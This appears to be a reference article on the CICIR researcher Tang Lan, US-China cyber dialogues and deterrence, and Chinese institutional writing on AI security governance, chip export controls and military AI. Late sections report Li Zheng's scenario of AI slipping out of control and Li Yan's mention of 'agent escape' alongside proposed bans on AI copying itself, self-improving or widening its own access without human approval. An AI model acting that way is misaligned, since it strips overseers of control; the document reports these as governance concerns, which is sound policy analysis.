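# Tang Lan of CICIR on cyberspace rules, AI security governance and US-China relations

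## Who is Tang Lan, and what is CICIR?

Tang Lan (唐岚) is a Chinese researcher who studies cybersecurity and US-China relations. In 2016 Tang was a deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute that studies foreign affairs and security. Tang co-wrote works on conflict in cyberspace in 2010 and 2016. During those years CICIR ran a series of meetings where Chinese and American officials and scholars discussed cyberattacks.

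The evidence for Tang's post at CICIR comes from April and June 2016. On 27 April, the national security website War on the Rocks published Segal and Tang's *Can the United States and China De-Conflict in Cyberspace?* (2016). The author note identifies Tang as deputy director at CICIR's Institute of Information and Social Development. Tang's co-author, Adam Segal, directed the program on digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. The article condensed a chapter in *U.S.-China Relations in Strategic Domains*, a longer study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US policy institute, edited by Tanner and Wang (2016). The study lists Tang as a team member from CICIR, without a job title.

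On 27 June 2016 Tang spoke on a panel in Beijing. The event notice, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Ensuring Strategic Stability and Prosperity in Cyberspace* (2016), lists Tang at the same rank in an "Institute of Information and Societal Development", a slightly different translation of the same unit's name. The Chinese notice, Carnegie's *保障网络空间的战略稳定和繁荣* (2016), gives the post as 信息与社会发展研究所副所长, deputy director of the institute for research on information and social development. June 2016 is the latest firm date for that post, and ten years on Tang may have left it, or left CICIR altogether. When Tang joined the institute is just as uncertain.

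The Chinese notice also establishes that Tang's name is written 唐岚, a name shared by a professor of communications engineering at Nanjing University. According to the university's faculty profile, *唐岚*, the professor took a doctorate at Southeast University in 2009 and works on sixth-generation mobile networks. The professor publishes in English as Lan Tang, and some of the papers deal with drones, jamming and eavesdropping, so a careless researcher could easily mistake them for work on cybersecurity policy.

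Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University whose family name is Xue, is also a different person from Tang Lan. Xue's institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, reported in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) that Xue spoke on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, at a public meeting on existential risks from AI. Anyone who confuses the two names would wrongly attribute Xue's public stance on AI catastrophe to Tang.

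### CICIR and the Chinese state

CICIR dates from 1965. The Statesman's Yearbook entry *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* (2018) describes it as influential. Its researchers study political, economic, diplomatic, military and social questions on every continent and in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Relations with the United States are a key field. Foreign scholars of Chinese policymaking generally hold that its most important readers are China's leaders and ministries, who receive internal papers that outsiders never see.

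Specialists outside China usually place CICIR under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and security service. In a 2011 profile, the Open Source Center, a US government office that monitored foreign publications, described the institute as affiliated with the ministry. CICIR describes itself as a body for research and consultation on international strategy and security.

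CICIR's foreign partners tend not to address its relationship to the Chinese government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, co-hosted cybersecurity talks with CICIR for years. In a notice of one meeting, CSIS (2011) wrote that the Chinese delegation came from CICIR "as well as several government organizations", which leaves it unclear whether CICIR is one itself. CSIS listed the foreign ministry, the armed forces, and the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology, but not the Ministry of State Security. It did not present the list as complete, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

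Tang's work, like other texts by CICIR researchers, may show how people close to Chinese officials frame a problem and which proposals they think worth raising with foreigners, but it is not a statement of policy. Chinese participants drew much the same distinction at talks that CICIR and CSIS held in November 2017. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) reports that the Americans asked how well articles by Chinese defense analysts reflected Chinese thinking on military cyber operations. The Chinese participants replied that the Americans should stick to official publications, such as the Chinese white paper on military strategy.

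That reply concerned military writers, but the same caution applies to a civilian institute. The reply was also convenient because, as Segal pointed out, the white paper contains no guidance on the problems the Americans had raised, such as how each side might signal its intentions or keep a cyber conflict from escalating. This is a good reason to keep reading writers like Tang, provided one reads them as informed individuals. Tang's co-authored work is harder to interpret, since a sentence in it may be a compromise that neither person would have written alone.

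### Track II and Track 1.5 talks

Diplomats call formal negotiation between governments Track 1. In a Track II dialogue, experts who do not represent their governments discuss policy. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials join the scholars but usually speak for themselves. The arrangement is meant to let people try out an idea or admit a worry without committing their government to anything.

CSIS dates the launch of its cybersecurity dialogue with CICIR to 2010. The two institutes' joint statement, which the homeland security consultant Paul Rosenzweig quoted on the legal website Lawfare, reports six formal meetings "since 2009" and several informal ones. Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue* reproduces the stated aims, which were to reduce misperceptions, make each country's legal authorities and approach clearer to the other, and find areas for cooperation, including agreement on norms.

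The fourth meeting took place at CICIR's headquarters on 30 and 31 May 2011. The American delegation was made up of academics, technical experts and people from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese side consisted of CICIR staff and people from the ministries and military bodies that CSIS named. Earlier sessions had dealt with sovereignty, national responsibility and the use of force in cyberspace.

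By January 2017 the series had reached its tenth round, which Segal attended and described in CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). Over the years the participants had also discussed scenarios, which some press reports wrongly called war games. Each side explained how it might respond to a given kind of cyberattack and what cooperation and communication it would expect from other states. The talks were off the record, so Segal gave only broad impressions and didn't attribute them to any person or organization. He also warned that the Chinese participants were not speaking officially and differed among themselves.

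These rules limit what outsiders can learn. After the November 2017 round, for instance, Segal could report what Chinese speakers had proposed, but not which speaker had made each proposal. They had suggested several ways forward for UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace, which had broken down that June. These included a General Assembly resolution on what the talks had achieved so far and a cyber counterpart to the UN committee whose work led to the Outer Space Treaty.

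Tang's attendance at the dialogue is undocumented. CSIS named no Chinese participants in its 2011 notice, and Segal named none in either of his 2017 accounts. Attendance would be unsurprising given Tang's subject and rank, and Tang's co-author went regularly, but this supports only a guess. Tang is on record as taking part in two other exchanges. One is a National Bureau of Asian Research project, run jointly with Peking University, whose members held seminars in Beijing and Honolulu. The other is the Carnegie panel of June 2016, but no single remark in the published summary can safely be attributed to Tang because it credits its points to "panelists" or "experts" as a group.

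Ideas from such meetings reach governments most directly through the officials who attend, who can take home what they heard. They also reach governments through joint statements and reports. Tanner and Wang urged both countries to expand Track 1.5 and Track II talks on sensitive questions so that the talks could inform the official process. In their joint statement, CSIS and CICIR claimed that their agreements had already "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". The hosts of a dialogue have every reason to think so, so the claim is worth checking against what the governments later did.

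The comparison partly supports them. In *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*, published by eWeek in August 2012, the technology journalist Robert Lemos reported that the two sides had discussed restricting online attacks, communicating better in a crisis and reducing the risk of attacks by third parties. They had reached no agreement on limiting cyber-espionage. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for crisis response, which fits the earlier discussion of crisis communication. But the best-known part of their agreement was a pledge not to steal trade secrets or intellectual property for commercial advantage, which is a form of cyber-espionage, and the think tanks' talks had produced no agreement on that subject. The talks may well have prepared officials for some of what followed, but the sequence of events alone does not prove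 that they caused it.

CICIR has used the same format with Europe. It and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, hosted the Sino-European Cyber Dialogue, which HCSS classes as Track 1.5. One meeting drew 42 participants, including representatives of 11 European governments, the European Union and Chinese ministries. The sixth meeting, in Hangzhou in November 2016, had 36 participants. HCSS says the Chinese government was among the dialogue's supporters. Harvard's Belfer Center, by contrast, used the label Track II for its own working group on the risks of cyber conflict, which included people from the US and Chinese technology sectors. Its Chinese partner was the China Institute for International Strategic Studies, not CICIR.

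### Terms in the debate

Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state has authority over the internet within its territory. Beijing promotes it internationally, while Washington has supported the free flow of data across borders and freedom of expression online. They disagree partly about what counts as a security problem. A government that treats some online content as a threat to social stability sees control of information as part of security policy, while American officials are more likely to call it censorship.

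Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyberattack and whether a state was behind it. The second is often harder. Carnegie's panelists agreed in 2016 that it can be hard to tell a state-sponsored attack from the work of an independent group or individual. Attribution is also political. At the January 2017 round of the CSIS-CICIR talks, the Chinese side was unconvinced by the US government's public case that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee. CFR wrote that many security specialists also found the technical detail thin, but that Beijing has a strategic interest in playing down Washington's ability to identify attackers. Some Chinese participants showed interest in leaving attribution to a neutral third party.

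Cyber deterrence is the attempt to discourage attacks on computer networks, either by threatening retaliation or by making the attacks unlikely to succeed. Retaliation depends on attribution, because a government has to know whom to punish. The punishment also has to be heavy enough to matter. In January 2017, some Chinese participants saw little deterrent value in the sanctions and expulsions of some diplomats with which the United States responded to the Russian hack. They thought the response came too late and was out of proportion to the harm Washington alleged.

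Norms of behavior are shared expectations about what states may do in cyberspace. They usually have no legal force. One example, from a UN expert group's 2015 report, is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.

AI security governance (人工智能安全治理) refers to the rules and institutions for limiting AI's dangers. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which an English reader may expect to concern accidents and loss of control, and "security", which they may expect to concern attackers and theft. A writer using the Chinese phrase doesn't have to choose between them. Translators have had trouble with the word before. In its English summary of the 2016 panel, Carnegie attached the Chinese term *xinxi anquan*, literally "information security", to the phrase "Internet use governance".

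The Chinese government uses yet another name, the Global AI Governance Initiative, for the principles for international AI rules that it issued in October 2023. Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute in Beijing, argue in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI risks are more complex and varied than those in traditional network and data security. They say that defenses are still at an exploratory stage, testing is harder, and existing management systems fit poorly. If they are right, expertise in cyber conflict, the older field in which Tang made a name, only partly carries over to AI.

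## What has Tang argued about conflict and rules in cyberspace?

Tang's work on cyberspace covers whether a state can deter attacks on its networks and which rules China and the United States might both keep. Tang's 2010 essay and a newspaper article from 2023 or later are about deterrence. The 2016 chapter with Adam Segal is mainly about rules.

### Does deterrence work in cyberspace?

Tang and Zhang Xin's essay "Can Cyber Deterrence Work?" appeared in *Global Cyber Deterrence* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2010), which the EastWest Institute, a policy institute, published shortly before its cybersecurity summit in Dallas. The institute had asked experts from China, the United States, Russia, India and Norway what an effective system of cyber deterrence would require. In the foreword, it declined to endorse any of their answers (EastWest Institute, 2010).

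Judging by the titles, the contributors were working on different problems. Harry Raduege, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote "Why America Needs a 'Cyber Triad'", a reference to the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. He argued for a particular American deterrent, while Tang and Zhang asked whether deterrence could work at all. Stein Schjølberg, a judge, wanted a United Nations treaty.

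A title is weak evidence of an argument, and other Chinese authors' views don't show how Tang and Zhang answered their question. Still, the wider debate helps explain why a Chinese researcher might put the question that way. Segal writes in *An Expansive, and Dangerous, Chinese View on Cyber Deterrence* that most Chinese analysts who publish openly discount the possibility of deterrence. Attackers are hard to detect and identify, some of them are not states, and no government can be sure what a retaliatory cyberattack will do.

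The newspaper China Defense Daily made a similar argument about the United States in particular, according to Segal's summary in *A Chinese View on Why Cyber Deterrence Is So Hard*. The newspaper acknowledged that the United States had ten of the world's 13 root servers (the machines at the top of the internet's address system), most of the core technology and far greater military resources. But it doubted that the Pentagon could detect an attack in time, prove who was behind it or retaliate with lasting effect, since damaged networks often recover quickly.

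Segal noted that American officials had been telling reporters they could identify specific Chinese hacking groups, which would strengthen deterrence if Beijing believed it, and that an article insisting deterrence cannot work may have been an attempt to undo that effect. The same suspicion applies to almost anything that people close to either government publish on the subject.

The later newspaper article gives a much better view of Tang's own thinking. *美欧强调"网络安全韧性"动向值得警惕* (roughly, "The US and European emphasis on 'cyber resilience' calls for vigilance") appeared on the website of the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper. The byline, 唐岚, and the subject both match the CICIR researcher, so this is very probably the same person.

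Tang divides American deterrence into denial, in which Washington displays strong capabilities so that opponents give up on attacking, and punishment by economic, legal, diplomatic or military means. Tang cites two American specialists, James Lewis of CSIS and Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who noticed that the White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 never used the word "deterrence". They took this as a sign that the policy had failed. Lewis wanted governments to assume that attacks will get through and to concentrate on limiting the damage.

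Tang concedes that a more connected society gives attackers more points to hit, that greater dependence on digital systems makes the consequences worse, and that no defense can stop every attack. But Tang compares resilience with a country's ability to survive a first nuclear strike, arguing that a resilient country recovers faster, has a population that can bear more, and can take the initiative in the next round of the confrontation.

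That comparison probably explains the word "vigilance" in the title. In Tang's account, a country that can withstand an attack is freer to keep fighting, so a policy that sounds purely defensive may still change the balance between rivals. The emphasis on initiative leaves out a more reassuring implication of the nuclear analogy, which is that neither country gains much by striking first if both can survive a first strike.

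Resilience has had support in China as well as the West. In *The Evolution of Chinese Perspectives on Cyber Deterrence and Attribution*, Eric Siyi Zhang and Rogier Creemers found that China at first built offensive capabilities, aiming at something like mutually assured destruction, then turned toward network resilience as its own society became more digital. Some American specialists still support deterrence. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) judges strategies that rely mainly on defense and resilience inadequate and argues for adding credible deterrence.

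### Who speaks in the 2016 chapter?

The National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) paired an American author with a Chinese one for each of four areas: the sea, nuclear weapons, cyberspace and outer space. Two groups of senior advisers, some of them serving or former officials, gave the authors feedback.

Segal and Tang's chapter first sets out American interests and American views of China, then Chinese interests and Chinese views of America. Segal may well have drafted the American half and Tang (whom the author note calls "she") the Chinese half, but both signed the whole chapter, and unlike the nuclear chapter, it has no footnotes naming the author of each national perspective.

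In the Chinese half, the two authors also often report what other people think. They write, for example, that "a few Chinese analysts" believe Washington is strongly influenced by Cold War thinking and wants to endanger the Chinese regime. A little later they remark that senior Chinese officials are usually calmer and more rational than Chinese scholars. It would be a misreading to quote the first passage as Tang's opinion. The recommendations are safer to use, because the authors make them in their own voice.

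### Where the two countries disagreed

Washington's case for the free flow of information rested on both rights and commercial interests. American companies ran nine of the ten most popular websites in India, and the State Department had spent about $100 million between 2008 and 2012 on work such as training online activists and developing tools to get around censorship. Segal and Tang write that Beijing saw these programs as an attempt to topple the regime, whose stability was its core security concern. Beijing also saw a double standard, because the United States spied through the same networks that it wanted other countries to keep open. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had defended the agency's use of America's position in the network by calling it "a home game for us".

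The United States preferred to treat cyberspace as a global commons, while China favored cyber sovereignty. Washington also held that existing international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied there. Many Chinese scholars suspected that this would preserve America's first-mover advantage, and Chinese officials thought principles such as neutrality and proportionality too difficult to apply to cyberattacks.

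CICIR has since helped write a fuller definition of cyber sovereignty, but Tang's name is not attached to the project. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019), a joint text by CICIR, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University, treats cyberspace as the latest domain to which sovereignty has extended, after land, sea, sky and outer space. In the Chinese version, the three institutions define cyber sovereignty as a state's supreme authority at home, and independence abroad, over its networks and the people, conduct and information on them. From this they derive a right to choose policies without outside interference and a right to take part as an equal in making international rules. A 2021 revision lists ten experts, of whom Li Yan is the only one from CICIR.

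Each country took the other's preparations for defense as preparations for attack. In its 2015 cyber strategy, the Pentagon promised to "build and maintain viable cyber options", and to Chinese readers it looked as if the US military had finished preparing for war, with China as the first target. Chinese military writers discussed striking command centers early in a conflict, and then transport, communications and supply networks. They thought the threat of such damage might keep the United States out of a regional war, since it depended more on its networks than China did.

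The United States and China may not mean the same thing by "deterrence." *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a study by the US research organization RAND, describes two ideal types and warns that neither government always fits its own. In the American type, a state announces clear lines in advance and punishes anyone who crosses them. In the Chinese type, it keeps the lines vague so that other countries have to guess where they are and act cautiously. The Chinese term, *weishe*, also covers forcing someone to act, which American theorists treat separately as compellence.

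Tang put her name to the chapter's proposal that the two governments discuss thresholds for the use of force and be more open about military doctrine. She did so even though, if RAND is right, a weaker power that benefits from ambiguity would be giving up more than a stronger one.

The last dispute was over foreign technology. A Chinese magazine reported in 2012 that 90 percent of China's microchips and network equipment, and 65 percent of its firewalls and encryption products, relied on imported technology. American firms such as Cisco and IBM had earned huge sums supplying China's networks, while the United States kept out the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, citing national security. When China drafted rules requiring "secure and controllable" technology, the United States objected. Segal and Tang present the Chinese reply, that the weaker country has reason to worry about the stronger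 one and not the reverse, as common sense.

Half of that reply is now outdated. Dutch military intelligence now puts China "on an even footing" with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities, as the security news site OODA Loop reported in *Competing with China in Cyberspace*. The worry about suppliers has held up better, since a country can have strong offensive capabilities and still depend on foreign chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyber Lessons From Russia's War in Ukraine* finds that Chinese researchers still urge their country to depend less on technology that its adversaries control.

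### An incident in the South China Sea

Segal and Tang's War on the Rocks article gives an example of how a cyberattack could turn a small confrontation into a large one. American and Chinese forces operate close together in the South China Sea. If an incident occurred there and hackers then attacked communication, computer and transport networks, Beijing and Washington would lose some control over their forces in the area. They would also be less able to tell each other whether they meant to escalate or back down, just when clear messages would be most useful.

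Independent "patriotic hackers" may join in, and leaders would struggle to tell their attacks from official ones. If an attack does physical damage or disrupts the economy, the public will demand a response. Another danger, according to the NBR chapter, is that defense planners in both countries seem to assume the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace, which gives each country a motive to strike first.

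The example describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and its weakest assumption is that somebody would attack those networks at all. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), the most detailed test of the idea, suggests that the trouble could begin before any attack. Most cyberattacks need advance work inside the target's network, which specialists call operational preparation of the environment, and the victim can't easily tell this from ordinary spying. The paper concludes that this confusion could escalate a future US-China crisis without either side intending it, although leaders might choose to avoid such escalation.

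The same study found that Chinese writers acknowledged the difficulty of telling preparation from attack but did not discuss how this difficulty might lead to escalation. The 2016 chapter is at least a partial exception, because Segal and Tang warned in it that one government might see an intrusion as ordinary spying while the other saw it as preparation for war. They wanted a group of senior experts from both governments to clarify intentions, much as navies discuss incidents at sea.

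### Four recommendations and what became of them

Segal and Tang asked the two governments to carry out the September 2015 cyber agreement, continue talks on norms in bad times, keep attack capabilities away from non-state actors, and build up joint research.

The 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi included a pledge against stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage. It also set up a high-level dialogue to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with criminal investigations. At the first round, in December 2015, officials agreed on guidelines for such requests and planned exercises for the following spring.

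Early signs were encouraging. Soon after the chapter came out, Segal, in a post also called *Reducing and Managing U.S.-China Conflict in Cyberspace*, cited a Financial Times report in which security companies described a marked fall in intrusion attempts from China, but he added that there were still plenty of skeptics. Their doubts were reasonable, because either compliance or more careful hacking would reduce the number of detected intrusions.

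From the American point of view, the improvement did not last. US analysts accuse Chinese state-backed groups, including APT10 and APT41, of stealing intellectual property as well as spying on government and defense targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence still calls China the most active and persistent cyber-espionage threat to the United States. Only the commercial theft would break the 2015 pledge, because neither government had promised to stop spying for political or military purposes. Many of the accusations since then are therefore weak evidence of whether China kept the pledge.

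China now makes detailed accusations of its own. In a *Global Times* commentary, Chen Qiang wrote that the NSA had attacked China's national time service center for more than two years, using malicious code and previously unknown software flaws, and had affected the center's services to communications and finance. If this is true, the attack bears on a different 2015 commitment, that neither country would be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Segal and Tang had foreseen problems with that commitment because the two governments might define critical infrastructure differently and nobody can inspect a state's cyber operations to check compliance.

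Such public accusations are a change for Beijing. According to Zhang and Creemers, China used to say that tracing an attack by technical means was nearly impossible and that naming culprits in public was counterproductive and hypocritical. Then a Chinese agency did so itself. The 2016 chapter proposed that the two countries agree on what counts as evidence, and that a joint forensics team practice on an attack against a third party. These ideas look more useful now that both governments name culprits in public, but also less likely to be adopted, because each would have to show the other how it identified them.

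The advice to protect talks from suspension came from experience. The two countries first agreed publicly to discuss military aspects of cybersecurity in May 2012, as Austin and Gady noted in *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China*. They announced a working group in April 2013. It stopped meeting after the US Justice Department indicted five alleged Chinese military hackers in May 2014, and the 2015 summit had to create new groups. Segal and Tang argued that governments most need such meetings when relations are worst, and so should not cancel them to express displeasure. That is sensible, but calling off a meeting is one of the easiest ways to show anger, and governments are reluctant to give it up. In the same NBR volume, Tanner and Wang observed that suspending military contacts had long served the same purpose.

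Under the proposal on non-state actors, officials would start by comparing ways of protecting infrastructure, then move on to sharing intelligence about particular groups and disrupting the spread of cyberweapons. The authors had the Islamic State in mind, which wanted such weapons and had reportedly recruited hackers in Western Europe. In their conclusion, they acknowledge a difficulty with this plan, which is that states often hand cyber operations to patriotic hackers, criminals and other proxies. A government that uses such people has mixed feelings about disarming them. The problem remained in 2025, when the Stimson Center described attackers, many backed by powerful states, who mix criminal and geopolitical aims.

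Joint research has produced the most results. Segal and Tang complained that few specialists understood both cyber issues and the two countries' foreign policies, and that Chinese institutes had been slower than American ones to build programs. Since then, American and Chinese scholars have published together on two of the hardest subjects in this chapter. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) covers cyber threats to the systems through which leaders command nuclear forces, where the loss of control in the South China Sea example would be most dangerous. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were increasingly damaging the relationship. Tang did not co-write either study.

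## What have Tang and CICIR said about AI security, technology competition and military AI?

A short search in Chinese and English found no article, interview or conference remark by Tang about AI, including AI risks, chip export controls, military AI and US-China talks on AI. The search may well have missed something, because search tools handle the name 唐岚 badly. Until such a text turns up, there is no basis for attributing a view on AI to her.

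The closest thing is a commentary by Tang on technology in general, published on 2 October 2015 on China-US Focus, a website that carries Chinese and American commentary. Xi Jinping had made a state visit to Washington a few days earlier and pledged that China would not shut out Western technologies and practices as it built up its internet economy and online defenses. Tang wrote that the pledge showed Beijing was sincere about dialogue. The commentary came seven years before Washington cut off China's supply of the most advanced AI chips, so it may not reflect Tang's current view.

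Other people at CICIR have written about AI. In 2024 the institute and 14 other Chinese institutions launched the *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences listed first. The report lists no individual authors, and because 15 institutions had to agree on the text, it is a poor guide to any one institution's views.

The signed work is more useful. Li Zheng, of CICIR's Institute of American Studies, published two short commentaries in 2024, *Navigating the Complex World of AI* in January and *Is there room for China-U.S. cooperation in AI technologies?* in November. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's Institute of Science, Technology and Cyber Security, wrote a 20-page article for the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026). The serial comes from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai.

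### Which dangers do they describe?

Li Zheng groups AI's dangers by when they may arise. For now, the risks are hard to measure and the benefits look enormous, so governments resist rules as binding as those on climate change or cybercrime. In the medium term, Li expects AI to spread through open-source software, which outsiders can copy and alter, until a loose international elite of engineers has more direct influence on it than any country or company. Regulators would then struggle to trace a danger to its origin. In the long run, a breakthrough could surprise every regulator and AI could turn against human society, and all its benefits would vanish at once. Li attributes the fear of losing control to "some experts" and describes the scenario at some length without saying how likely it is.

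The forecast about engineers has proved the least accurate. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned of a "disruptive upgrade" in what AI can do for hackers. As Martin reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026), Chen named two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, both from large American companies. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

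Chen's article differs in emphasis from the CICIR texts, although foreign specialists usually place CICIR under his ministry. His list of six major risks begins with threats to China's political, institutional and ideological security, above all from people who use AI to produce rumors cheaply and in bulk. The CICIR texts also cover disinformation, but none addresses the security of the political system as bluntly.

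In the 2024 report, the 15 institutions picked ten "key issues" and put national sovereignty first. False content, unreliable algorithms, data leaks, product liability and copyright each get a heading, but the gravest dangers get only part of a sentence each. AI "losing control" appears under "Human-Machine Emotions and Bioethics", next to the worry that people will become attached to chatbots, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks appear under social change. A committee's headings are weak evidence of what its members fear most, but the report contains very little about how to prevent a catastrophe.

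Li Yan gives much more space to extreme risks. Li argues for urgency with a version of the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to control, and that by the time the harms are obvious, people depend on it too much to change course. Li argues that AI makes this worse because models change within weeks or months while governments take years to negotiate. Li mentions automated cyberattacks, cross-border deepfake fraud and "agent escape" (AI programs escaping the systems meant to contain them) as problems that erupted in 2025 and 2026.

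Li proposes a system of red and yellow lines. A model crosses a red line if it could credibly lead to mass casualties, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. Its developer would have to stop research and deployment at once and let a third party verify the danger. Models that show unexpected abilities or overstep their limits cross a yellow line and would face a full assessment, closer monitoring and restrictions on use.

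Li also wants outright bans on AI helping anyone design dangerous biological agents, carrying out large destructive cyberattacks on its own, or deceiving the public on a large scale for political ends. Li would bar AI from copying itself, improving itself or extending its own access across computer systems without human approval.

This program is fairly demanding, and Li Yan leaves its hardest parts open. Li Yan doesn't say who would decide which pathways are credible. Verification would also require rival powers to let outsiders examine their most valuable work, which seems unlikely if, as Li Yan writes, governments are too suspicious of each other to build effective trust in data sharing or joint risk assessment.

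### Who should make the rules?

The Chinese government set out its own proposals in the Global AI Governance Initiative before any of these texts appeared. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), date the initiative to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure program, in October 2023. Beijing proposes that countries test and assess AI systems by level of risk, protect personal data, and respect the laws and sovereignty of any country to which they supply AI. It also asks for a larger voice for developing countries and supports United Nations discussions on a new international institution to govern AI.

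The 15 institutions address most of this in their AI report. They call the UN the main channel for global AI governance and want a governing body under it. They also want developing countries to have more say, since most of the leading companies are in richer countries. Their first principle is that each country may choose its own way of developing and governing AI, which resembles an argument made in the debate over the internet. Three of the 15, the Shanghai Academy, Wuhan University and CICIR, jointly wrote the 2019 text on cyber sovereignty.

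In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. Like Beijing, he appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations. But Beijing sees a UN body in which every state has a voice as protection for weaker countries against stronger ones, while Kratsios sees such a body as a threat to a country's freedom to act.

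Li Yan also gives the UN the leading role and notes that in 2025 the General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. But the article's practical advice relies much less on the UN than its stated principles suggest. Li wants governments to begin with small, technical and preferably uncontroversial projects between two or a few countries, such as testing models or sharing information about risks, and let larger arrangements grow out of them. Countries that already agree with each other would go first, as a "core governance circle".

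This idea has some merit, given how little binding law the large summits have produced, but it is hard to reconcile with other Chinese positions. In the 2024 report CICIR had joined in condemning "exclusive blocs", and a circle of like-minded countries could easily become one. Such a circle might also leave out either the United States or China, in which case its agreements would not constrain half of the most advanced work. Li makes no specific proposal for cooperation between the two countries.

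### How did chips become a governance question?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, chiefly to hold back China's military. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The timing is probably a coincidence, since governments usually take more than a day to draft such documents. But Beijing does object to measures of this kind in the Initiative, where it opposes putting up barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

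The objection follows from another principle in the same document, that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Training an advanced model takes many advanced chips, so if countries have that right, a government that withholds the chips is interfering with it. On this reasoning, export controls are a breach of good governance as well as a trade dispute. Washington could hardly endorse the whole Initiative without conceding that its own policy was wrong.

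CICIR's researchers have argued against American restrictions. In August 2023, Han Liqun wrote about President Joe Biden's order restricting US investment abroad. Han predicted many unintended consequences and warned other countries about what Han called America's duality and changeability, according to the summary on China-US Focus. The 15 institutions wrote that "technological blockades" by unnamed countries would seriously disrupt the development and governance of AI if nobody restrained them. They almost certainly meant the United States, since their survey of national policies describes US chip controls as a way of keeping America in the lead.

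Li Zheng argues that export controls can't remove the most important risks of AI, because those risks don't come from competition between countries. The controls might even add to the risks, because splitting the world's technology into separate systems could hide some lines of development from regulators and leading scientists. Li also doubts the American position that the two countries can compete over technology and still cooperate on its dangers, as they eventually did on climate change and cybersecurity. Li argues that sanctions worsen the atmosphere for talks and make each government more likely to misread the other.

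Li is right that a chip ban does nothing to stop an American laboratory from losing control of its own model. But Washington's main aim was to keep AI from a rival's armed forces, and a ban can serve that aim without addressing loss of control. Someone who fears a race might also think that slowing one competitor would allow more time for safety work, an argument Li's commentary does not address.

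By November 2024 Li had stopped discussing export controls, at least in public. The second commentary, which the Chinese state website China.org.cn produced and distributed through an American press-release service, doesn't mention them. Li suggests instead that the two countries share medical data, develop drugs together, monitor the environment, work on self-driving vehicles, train more specialists, and discuss ethics and global governance. Some of these projects involve medical records and detailed road data, which a suspicious government would want to keep at home, and Li lists threats to national security and personal information among AI's dangers.

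Li Yan's article is more even-handed about security than the 2024 report. Li Yan accepts that governments have legitimate reasons to put national security first, but argues that stretching the term to cover ordinary competition leads to separate supply chains, incompatible standards and barriers to data. Li Yan also warns that letting AI spread with no restrictions could help people who want to use it for mass surveillance or attacks.

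On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but lets foreigners keep using Chinese AI through websites and apps. Technology already public is exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

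Beijing can argue that licensing some exports to all countries is different from denying chips to one, and the exemptions lend that argument some support. But the draft makes it harder for Beijing to object to unilateral controls as such. It also weakens Li Zheng's position, because a government that restricts exports to prevent misuse evidently believes export controls can help address AI's risks.

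### Military AI

The 2024 report excludes military AI on the grounds that it belongs to a separate international process. The Initiative addresses military AI only through a general request that all countries, especially major powers, develop it prudently and responsibly.

Li Yan goes further, arguing that military AI gives commanders less time to decide, lowers the threshold for using force and makes misjudgment more likely, so a skirmish could grow into a large confrontation. In 2016, Segal and Tang described a similar danger in the South China Sea, but there the cause would be hackers cutting communications. Li wants humans to keep the final say over autonomous weapons and wants a ban on lethal attacks that no human supervises.

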